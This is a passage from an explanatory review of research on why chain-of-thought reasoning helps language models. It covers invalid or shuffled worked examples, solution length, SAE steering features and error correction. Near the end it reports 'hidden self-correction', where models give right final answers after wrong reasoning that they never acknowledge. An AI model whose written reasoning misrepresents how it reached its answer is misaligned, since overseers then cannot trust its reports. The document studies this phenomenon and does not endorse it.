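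Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, went further and made the reasoning in every example invalid. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The faulty solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to get the correct answer of 39. With such examples, InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, kept nearly three-quarters of its gain from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K.

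| Steps in the worked examples | Required intermediate results found in the model's own text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% |
| Correct | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.8% | 39.5% |
| In scrambled order | 25.2% | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant to the example's question | 9.6% | 11.0% |

This is weak evidence that models don't use the content of their reasoning, because the worked examples are about other questions and none of their numbers belong to the question the model has to answer. The model still writes its own working for that question. Wang and colleagues read that working and found that when the answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always valid too. In those cases the model had written correct intermediate results that it could read, so if text serves as memory, the mistakes about Leah's chocolates shouldn't have mattered.

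The table's middle column supports this reading. Accuracy falls roughly in line with the share of required intermediate results that the model wrote down, and it is lower with irrelevant examples than with no steps. This is only a correlation, since a model that is failing at a problem for any reason will tend to get both the steps and the answer wrong.

Faulty examples do more harm when they lead the model to make errors in its own text. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also asked PaLM whether sentences such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" were plausible. The correct examples name the player's sport and the activity's sport, then compare them. When the examples got the sports wrong, the model no longer connected player and activity properly, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, worse than guessing.

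### Training on another problem's working

Training a model on wrong working is a stronger test than putting wrong working in its prompt, because training changes what the model itself writes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned to give only the path. Others learned to first write a log of A\* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, listing each cell it considered and that cell's estimated cost. The researchers trained a third set of models on shuffled logs, so that each maze came with the log from a different maze.

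On mazes of the kind used in training, models trained only on the paths solved 10.0%, those also trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled logs solved 83.3%. None of the logs that the shuffled-log models wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. The difference between correct and shuffled logs was larger for models trained on a more open, cave-like type of maze. On a second cave-like type that they hadn't trained on, the correct-log model solved 62.1% and the shuffled-log model solved 95.4%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy further without making the shuffled-log models' logs any more valid.

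As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the logs, accuracy fell, then rose again as the share neared 100%. They conclude that it matters more for a model's intermediate tokens to be consistent than correct.

A log of the wrong maze can't store the search of the right one, at least not in a form that someone who knows A\* could read, so I don't see how ordinary memory could explain the gain of over 70 points. The log's tokens may provide positions where the model has learned to do useful computation, as the added-computation explanation proposes. The model might also encode information about the real maze in its choice of log entries, which a check for valid A\* steps would miss. Or the benefit may come during training, since a long log gives the model much more to learn from than a path alone. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to alter the logs while a trained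 model is running, as Zhu and colleagues did with multiplication. The maze task is also unusual because the answer is a series of moves, which lets the model keep track of its position as it writes.

Similar experiments with pretrained models have given less striking results. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small models on question-answering data in which each explanation named the wrong type of question and the wrong supporting fact, followed by the right answer. They compared this with training on correct explanations and on answers alone. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

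| Dataset | Answers alone | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| bAbI (short logic stories) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| MARCO (real search queries) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |

On the first two datasets, correct explanations did worse than none, so we can't learn much from those datasets about why explanations help. Explanations made a large difference only on MARCO, where incorrect ones produced about three-quarters of the gain that correct ones did. But the model trained on wrong supporting facts still cited the right passage 52.5% of the time on MARCO, more often than the model trained on correct facts (40.6%). Its explanations were evidently much better than the ones it was trained on.

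Reasoning that leads to a wrong final answer can still be useful. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on chains of thought from a stronger model can work better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions, even when all the chains end in wrong answers. Many of them contain correct intermediate steps.

### Longer text with the same content

If relevant words help just by being present, a longer version of the same reasoning should improve answers more than a shorter one. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that it does in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 add steps, but no new facts, to the worked examples in prompts for GPT-3.5. With one method of constructing examples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. Merging steps to shorten the examples lowered accuracy to about that of a prompt with no examples. Telling the model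 "you must think more steps" also raised its score, from 64.1% to 76.1%.

Jin and colleagues also put one error into each worked example, found that it hardly mattered on arithmetic, and inferred that a chain's length matters more than its accuracy. That goes too far. The error they print is "10 + 8 = 48" instead of "10 + 38 = 48", and the next sentence gives the correct sum. The added steps also included restating the current state, setting up equations and checking the answer, all of which could help a model for reasons other than length. The results come from the best number of steps for each dataset, and longer examples did slightly worse on a few of the eight datasets. Finally, they changed the examples but did not control the model's own text, which may have changed in content as well as length.

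Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate the two. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and looked for pairs of solutions that followed the same plan, where the longer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. Both solutions came unedited from the same model. A language model judged whether the plans matched, and the numbers in the solutions were masked so that it couldn't rely on the results.

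Matching the plans matters because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, which can make longer thinking look harmful. Among unmatched samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, but the correlation almost disappeared once the plans were the same.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the longer solutions were on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek trained the smaller R1-Distill models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The second judge was Claude Opus 4.8.

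| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For the 13 independently trained reasoning models, the difference was −0.005, or half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to zero. The +0.019 for R1-Distill seems specific to those models, because other groups' models with the same base, teacher and recipe showed no such gain. On the easier GSM8K, length helped some models without reasoning training, by as much as 7.9 points for Mistral-7B.

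Wang and Reid then had a language model label the function of the extra tokens in the longer solutions, without telling it which solution was correct. Checking was more common when the longer solution was the correct one, but elaboration and repetition were not. This may explain part of the result from Jin and colleagues, who had added a checking step to their examples.

On MATH-500, the comparison depends entirely on a language model's judgment of what counts as the same plan. The second judge is independent of the first and mostly agrees with it, but it is also a language model. The comparison also excludes, by design, cases where a model used the extra length to find a different plan, and long reasoning may help most in those cases.

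#### Rewritten solutions

In a more controlled test, Wang and Reid had models rewrite solutions in a short and a long version with the same calculations. The short version might read "6 + 8 = 14", while the long one would explain in full sentences that someone had six toys and bought eight more. They masked the numbers in both, added one version after the question, and had a model complete the answer. They did this with four models on eight benchmarks.

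The long version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations by at least one of two tests for whether the versions were equivalent. This count is generous, and many of the differences could be due to chance. With a language model as judge, typical gains were 1 to 4 points. The largest gain was 27.6 points, for one model on a task of joining the last letters of words, and the largest loss was 20.6 points, for another model on tracking coin flips.

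The estimated gain depends on the equivalence test. A classifier based on the structure of the calculations rejected long versions more often than short ones, and gave estimates three to four times as large as those from the judge, which tended to accept long versions. The rewrites are also unlike anything the models would write. In a pilot, the first token of all 335 long rewrites differed from the model's own choice.

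In a stricter test on four arithmetic benchmarks, the researchers replaced every number with a generic placeholder, and the advantage of the long version grew by a median factor of 3.24. For Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems, the advantage rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. Without numbers, the text can't store results, so any help it gives must come from conditioning. A sentence about toys given away still indicates subtraction, while "6 + 8 = 14" becomes a row of placeholders.

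But the gap could have grown only because the short version became useless. It's also unclear what the stricter test removed, since the main experiment already masked all numbers, according to the paper. Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test, not a measure of the normal effect.

A final experiment gave six models reference solutions to GSM8K problems in versions of different lengths. A version of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points compared with no solution. Longer versions added less, from 2 points for the strongest model to 33 for Mistral-7B. The researchers also padded the short version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Five of the six models gained essentially nothing from this or lost a little, and Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points, so the paper's summary that filler "recovers none" of the gain is almost right. A version with about 139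 words of real explanation beat the padded one on every model, by 2 to 25 points.

### Which half the evidence supports

Two smaller experiments by Wang and Reid help decide between memory and conditioning. In one, they condensed models' own solutions from 300 words to about 27 while preserving the calculations, and found no detectable loss of accuracy in 300 cases. In the other, they replaced a correct step with a wrong one in the solution to the question the model was answering. This lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points on GSM8K. On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions, models scored 9 to 34 points lower than they did with no solution to read.

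So a model can lose most of the words with almost no loss of accuracy, but one wrong step in the working for its own question lowers accuracy substantially. We would expect this if the text serves as memory, and it agrees with the multiplication experiments. I think the memory half of the claim is well supported for tasks that need a series of dependent results. It is weaker for easy problems, where a model can often answer correctly without reading what it wrote.

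The evidence supports a narrow version of the conditioning explanation. Naming the right intermediate fact helps when training hasn't linked the question directly to the answer, and a clear description of what to calculate seems to raise scores by a few points, especially for weaker models. The comparison of models' own solutions contradicts the broader idea that more words on the topic make the right answer more likely.

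The maze results fit neither half, because training produced a very large gain from text about the wrong problem. The size of a gain therefore doesn't show whether a model is using the content of its text.

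## Feature activation: text as a switch for careful analysis

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic, even though the sentence contains nothing from the question. A model can't use it the way it uses a written intermediate result such as 74. According to the feature-activation explanation, such words in a prompt or at the start of a reply act as a switch, turning on internal features that make the model work carefully.

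There are two versions of this claim. In the weak version, the features cause the model to write out its steps, and those steps improve the answer, perhaps by serving as memory. In the strong version, the features improve the computation itself, so that each forward pass finds or combines facts more reliably whatever the model writes. If someone turned on the features and asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the model would write "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6" before answering under the weak version. Under the strong version, it would be more likely to get 80 even if it had to answer at once.

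To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to turn on the features while holding the text fixed. The simplest way is to have the model answer without writing anything first. Showing that a prompt changes the model's activations isn't enough, since even meaningless tokens change them.

### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Steering requires a direction to add to the residual stream. The simplest way to get one is to subtract one average from another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this with three R1-Distill models. They collected chains of thought on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages where a model did something characteristic, such as backtracking, which means abandoning one approach for another. For each layer they then computed

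u = (average activation around backtracking) − (average activation over all chains)

If the residual stream had only two entries, averaging (5, 2) around backtracking and (1, 2) overall, u would be (4, 0). The researchers scaled each vector to the typical size of an activation and chose the layer where adding it should most change the next-token prediction. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

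A difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets. If a model mostly backtracks on hard problems, u may partly stand for difficulty. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate such mixtures. The ones trained by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, take an activation x with 4,096 entries and work in two steps:

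z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first step scores each of 65,536 features, keeps the 50 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those 50 features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and c to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features can be active at a time, each tends to specialise in something a person can recognise. To steer with feature i, the experimenter replaces x with x + αfᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's direction and α is the strength. If α is too high, the model starts to repeat itself.

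An SAE doesn't label its features, so researchers have to find the ones connected with reasoning among tens of thousands. Most look for features that are more active in reasoning than in something else. Fang and colleagues instead looked for features that make words typical of a strategy more likely, then tested which of them worked. Much of the disagreement about "reasoning features" is about how to select them.

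### One feature at the first token

In a January 2026 experiment, researchers compared two prompts on 1,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K training set. One prompt told the model to give the answer directly, and the other asked for numbered logical steps. The researchers picked the features whose activity at the start of the reply differed most between the prompts. Then they gave the model new problems with the direct prompt and used these features to steer the model at the first generated token only.

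In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a single feature (number 8629) at one token raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%. The step-by-step prompt reached 79.3%, so steering recovered 89% of the prompt's gain. Steering random features from the same layer gave 26.1% on average. The researchers tested six models from three families, but they steered five features at once in the Qwen models and ten in the Gemma models.

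Steering also increased the average length of Llama's replies from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 29 for random features. Eighty-three tokens are enough for a complete solution to most GSM8K problems, since Wang and Reid's condensed solutions needed only about 27 words. The steered model still wrote out reasoning, even without an instruction to do so, so the result strongly supports the weak version but provides almost no evidence about the strong one.

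The timing also fits the weak version. Steering with feature 8629 had much less effect at the second token than at the first, and almost none soon after. If the feature improved calculation, steering should also help later, while the model is calculating. The feature's natural activity peaked early and then faded, and it was no higher in correct replies to the step-by-step prompt (0.10) than in wrong ones (0.12). The researchers conclude that the feature marks the start of a reasoning mode and doesn't affect how well the model reasons.

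Whether prompts normally work through this feature is less clear. Across 200 problems, its peak activation in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The researchers call this a strong association, but the correlation is only 0.14, so the choice of prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation. With the step-by-step prompt, the standard deviation was 0.41, four times the average. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so the feature must have been almost inactive in most of those replies, which presumably contained reasoning anyway. The steering strength was 15, far above the natural level if the two scales are comparable. The experiment shows that this feature can start a chain of thought, but prompts may usually start one in some other way.

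### Suppression and harder questions

Conversely, when the researchers suppressed the features under the step-by-step prompt, accuracy fell, which they take as confirmation that the features help cause the reasoning. But suppression can lower a score for other reasons. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the three most active SAE features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only while it was writing its chain of thought. This damaged the model's mathematical notation and its habit of putting the final answer in a box. Suppressing one of the features also made the output longer and more repetitive.

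Cheng and colleagues chose features by total activity, so theirs may have more general functions than feature 8629. But in the January experiment, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, and the step-by-step prompt required a fixed closing sentence. A model that reasoned well but no longer followed the format could be marked wrong. A better test would also suppress equally active features unrelated to reasoning, as a control, and have someone read the answers.

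On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered the score. The researchers point out that step-by-step prompts don't reliably help there either. The weak version predicts this, because starting a chain of thought is useful only where writing one is. The result is harder to explain under the strong version, since more reliable computation should help with hard science questions.

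A cap on reply length could also lower scores by cutting off long answers. That might explain some of the losses, but not the failures the researchers describe, in which strong steering made models skip the reasoning and answer immediately.

### Steering a base model to reason

The January experiment started with models that were answering briefly, so it couldn't separate the effect of the features from the effect of writing more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compared models that could all write at length. It tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage steering alone could give to its base model, the version before reasoning training.

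They first trained a small SAE on the reasoning model's sentences, which sorted them into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they then trained a steering vector in the base model, using places where the two models predicted different next tokens. To solve a new problem, both models process the text so far. If they predict the same token, that token goes into the text. If not, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model generates the next token while steered with that category's vector.

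The researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. In four pairs, developers had trained the reasoning model by reinforcement learning. In another four they had used distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's text. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. These are some of the results on MATH-500; ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
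|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across all three sets, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. The second figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. The size of the gap doesn't explain the difference, because at 32 billion parameters both kinds of model outscored their base models by similar margins, yet steering added 20.7 points for the reinforcement learning pair and 5.4 for the distilled pair.

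Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities that its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that recovery could also be low for distilled models because their method failed to find the right vectors.

The base model and the steered model could both write up to 2,048 tokens, so being allowed to write can't explain the gain. Steering affected which kind of step the model took next. This supports more than the weak version, in which the features only get the writing started, but it doesn't support the strong version, because the improvement comes through better text.

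The steered model also gets a lot of help from a trained reasoning model, which reads along and decides when to steer and towards what. A small network trained on that model's choices sets the strength. Controls on two of the pairs show that this help isn't enough by itself. Full steering recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets, while choosing categories at random recovered 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the models perform worse than they did without steering.

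The researchers also argue that steering is too rare to pass on the answers, since it occurs at only 5% to 12% of tokens in the successful pairs. Its rarity doesn't rule this out, because thirty choices among ten categories can carry about 100 bits and a three-digit answer needs only 10. However, nothing suggests that the categories encode answers.

### The same direction in two models

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked more closely at one pair, Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran the distilled model's chains of thought through the base model and computed a steering vector from the base model's activations. The best activations came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

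Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations worked about as well and pointed in a similar direction (the cosine similarity was 0.74, where 1 means identical directions). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Both models seem to represent the same thing, but only the distilled one has learned to respond to it by backtracking.

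This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' result for the same pair, in which steering the base model recovered essentially none of the gap. Turning on a direction has little effect in a model that hasn't learned to use it, so activating a "careful analysis" feature won't work in every model.

The study is limited to one pair of models, and it counts words rather than correct answers. The researchers judged that about 83% of the sentences picked out by the word count were backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" noticeably more often, though the vector had a clearly larger effect. The direction was active in much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several signals the model combines.

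### Reasoning features or common phrases

Text that contains reasoning uses words like "wait", "but" and "let" much more often, so a feature that is more active on such text may be detecting these words rather than the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished chains of thought from ordinary web text.

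The researchers first took the tokens or short phrases that activated a feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. This doesn't turn the text into reasoning, but between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the model, layer and set of reasoning chains. This range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. With one set of mathematical reasoning chains, 45 of the 100 features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B responded, 23 of them strongly. At layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, 89 responded, 66 of them strongly.

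Gemini 3 Pro examined 248 of the features that hadn't responded. It guessed what each feature detected, then had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on real reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, keeping the meaning but reducing the activation to less than 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

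#### Why sparsity favours phrases

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose the activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue that is always the same, such as the direction for "wait". The other depends on how the model phrases and divides up the reasoning, so it is spread over many directions and differs each time. In their simplified model,

h = a·v₁ + b·g

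where v₁ is the cue's direction and g is a random vector over k − 1 other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. An SAE pays a penalty λ for activity in its features. If its features match these directions perfectly, the best it can do is to shrink every coordinate by λ/2 and set anything smaller than that to zero.

With a = b = 1, 100 other directions and a threshold of λ/2 = 0.2, the SAE shrinks the cue from 1 to 0.8. The rest of the activation has the same total size, but it is spread over 100 directions, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.1 and around 95 of the 100 fall below the threshold. The survivors retain roughly 1% of this part's squared length, compared with 64% for the cue. The SAE therefore keeps the phrase and loses almost everything else, even though it has directions for all of it. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number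 of features.

The argument shows that this can happen, but not that it explains any particular feature. Real reasoning may include regular components that are common to many problems, and those would survive as easily as "wait". Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their tests, and they say their results apply to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. A feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or a language model could spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the tests alone. Features that fail the tests may still be useful for controlling a language model.

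Their steering test is the weakest part of the paper. They steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three features, one at a time, at twice each feature's maximum natural activity. The score on a set of competition problems stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On GPQA it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The paper describes these as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Steering this strong may simply have disrupted the model. These results don't contradict the January experiment, in which the steered model was answering briefly and steering gave no further benefit once a prompt had already started the reasoning.

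#### Controls for wording

This objection applies less to the January experiment in one respect. The experiment compared two prompts on the same problems, so the topic and style of the text couldn't have created the contrast. The researchers also tried other prompts, such as "Think carefully before answering" and "Explain how you get the answer", which activated feature 8629 at least as much as the step-by-step prompt did, so the feature doesn't respond only to the phrase "step by step".

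But besides requesting reasoning, the prompts all include an instruction to finish with "Therefore, the answer is", which the direct prompt lacks. A feature that responded to this instruction would also pass the test. The feature might instead represent a common opening of the reply, since the control varied the wording of the prompt but not of the answer. Forcing the model to begin with the word that steering produces, without changing its activations, could test this. If accuracy rose as much, it would suggest that steering the feature helps mainly by choosing the first word.

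Some evidence suggests that steering can do more than promote a word. According to Ward and colleagues' analysis, their vector doesn't directly make "wait" more likely. Fang and colleagues compared steering with raising the probability of a strategy's keywords. On competition problems, steering made the requested strategy more evident in 76% of cases, as rated by language models, compared with 41% for the keyword method. These results concern what the text looks like, though, and a feature can change the style of reasoning without improving it.

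The weak version can be true even if the features don't represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe how steering with a feature for "wait" could make a model write the word and then backtrack, because it already tends to backtrack after writing it. This would be the kind of switch the weak version proposes. Their objection is much more damaging to the strong version, which is true only if the features take part in the computation.

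### Evidence for better computation

*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, uses a suitable design for testing the strong version. They took features from a model's run with a chain of thought and inserted them into a run without one. But the study used Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which are too weak to solve many of its GSM8K problems.

Larger gains in accuracy usually come with changes in the text. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), steering with features linked to conversation improved reasoning by about 4% more than steering with features unrelated to reasoning. Positive steering also made the model argue with itself and shift perspective, while negative steering made it write flat statements without debate. A vector that promotes critique of earlier steps may likewise help by changing what the model writes next.

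The best support for the strong version comes from syllogisms, short arguments whose validity depends on their form. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with written reasoning on these arguments. Written reasoning scored 12% to 64% lower in relative terms, so changing activations can sometimes improve logical judgment more than writing out the steps. But the steering used small added components aimed at logical validity, so it is closer to training on the task than to a general switch. If a chain of thought activated the same representations, it should not have scored so much lower.

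The weak version is well supported on grade-school mathematics, although prompts may not normally act through the features researchers have found. For models trained by reinforcement learning, there is also good evidence that directions already present in the base model can improve the choice of each written step. The strong version has little support as an explanation of why writing helps. Repeating the January experiment with the answer forced immediately after the steered token would test it directly. A score near 24.5% would mean that the improvement came from the 83 tokens.

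## Error recovery: a chance to correct early mistakes

Steering can make a model backtrack, but backtracking only helps if the new approach is better than the old one. According to the error-recovery explanation, it often is. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can't delete a mistake from its context, but it can correct the mistake in later tokens, which it couldn't do if it had to answer immediately.

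Suppose a model listing atomic numbers writes "Tungsten is 47 and carbon is 6". Detection means the model's text or activations indicate that 47 is wrong, and correction means the model replaces it with 74. In a false correction, the model replaces a right result with a wrong one, for example by changing carbon's 6 to 12. In a confirmation, the model rechecks a result and keeps it, whether or not it is right.

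A model can be good at correcting mistakes but bad at finding them. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark for sudden changes of mind in reasoning, cites Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that models corrected mistakes better when given their locations. It also cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

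### The arithmetic of fixing and spoiling

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error makes the final answer wrong. If the model never corrects its errors, it succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If it corrects half of them, 99% of steps end up right and the probability of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Checking can also do damage. Let p be the probability that a step is right at first, c the share of wrong steps that the model corrects, and s the share of right steps that it spoils. After checking, a step is right with probability

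q = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

If the model spoils 0.5% of its right steps, q is 0.985 and the success rate falls from 82% to 74%, which removes about half the benefit. Above about 1%, the benefit is gone. This threshold is lower for more accurate models.

This calculation assumes that steps are independent and that errors are equally likely at every step of every problem and equally easy to fix. Real errors probably cluster on hard problems. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 90% of problems and gets each step right only 80% of the time on the rest. The average is still 98% per step, but the model now solves 90% of problems without any checking, and fixing half the errors raises this only to 91%, a gain of one point instead of 15.

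### Reflection after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what the models gain from this. The researchers collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line that gave a candidate answer, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

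Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The paper reports that reflections added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, though its detailed averages for token use range from 15% to 41%.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because most first answers were already right and didn't need correcting. A fairer measure is the net share of wrong first answers that reflection removed. By the paper's averages, this was 7% to 19%, depending on the model. It also varied greatly between sets of problems:

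| Problems | Qwen3-8B: first answer | Qwen3-8B: final answer | DeepSeek-R1-0528: first answer | DeepSeek-R1-0528: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% |

Reflection removed two-thirds of the errors in both models' first answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, but almost none on the competition problems of AIME 2024. Perhaps reflection mainly corrects slips on problems the models are able to solve. Measurement error could also explain some of the pattern. Human checkers accepted 94% of the extracted candidates, and a misread first answer followed by a correctly read one looks like a correction. This is less likely on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers and hard to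 misread.

The researchers also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. That 3.8-point drop is close to the 3.5 points they had attributed to this model's reflections.

Training on chains with more reflection helped mostly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two models on chains that ended after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. With chains from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest chains beat training on the shortest by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Chains that corrected a wrong answer helped the models no more than chains that only confirmed a right one. Reinforcement learning also mostly improved first answers, by 4.6 and 7.7 points in two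 models, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.3 and 0.1.

These results leave out corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model writes "Tungsten is 47, no, 74" and then adds 6, its first answer is 80 and the correction doesn't count as reflection. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate and 3,558 after it. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better error recovery.

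### Planted mistakes

Researchers can study how a model corrects earlier mistakes by inserting an error into a partial solution and checking whether the model recovers. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, such as an operator or a decimal point, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself.

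DeepSeek's R1 normally solved 96.4% of GSM8K problems, and solved 89.3% after a planted error. Two models without reasoning training, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, fell from about 95% to just over 40%. Three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters fell to around 10%. So larger models without reasoning training can recover mid-reply, but far less reliably than R1.

The reasoning model QwQ recovered from a bad opening in 66.4% of cases when it had written the opening itself, and in 24.0% when another model had written it. Its ability to catch errors seems to depend on the text looking like its own.

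Planted mistakes are probably easier to notice than natural ones. In one example, the question says a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text says 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B pointed out the conflict and used the right rate. When a model makes a mistake itself, it has usually assigned a high probability to the wrong token, so it is probably less likely to correct it later. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that using planted mistakes could make their test too easy.

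### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can also leave an error in its reasoning uncorrected and still give the right answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the start of a model's reasoning, stopping just after a miscalculation. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model continued from there and calculated that Janet makes $20. It then ended its reasoning and wrote a final answer in which 3 + 4 was 7, nine eggs remained, and Janet made $18.

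Phan and colleagues use the term "hidden self-correction" for cases where a model gives the right answer after wrong reasoning, without mentioning the mistake. Three R1-Distill models did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH-500 cases. They rarely fixed the error in the reasoning itself (under 6% of GSM8K cases). Qwen3-4B fixed the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and showed hidden self-correction in another 20.1%.

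Without planted errors, right answers followed wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of questions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the recovery rate for planted errors, because it is a share of all questions, most of which the model had reasoned through correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and it recovered on 1.9%, or about 11% of those cases. The other three models recovered in 5% to 9% of such cases. Even by this measure, the models recovered from natural errors much less often than from planted ones.

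#### The critique vector

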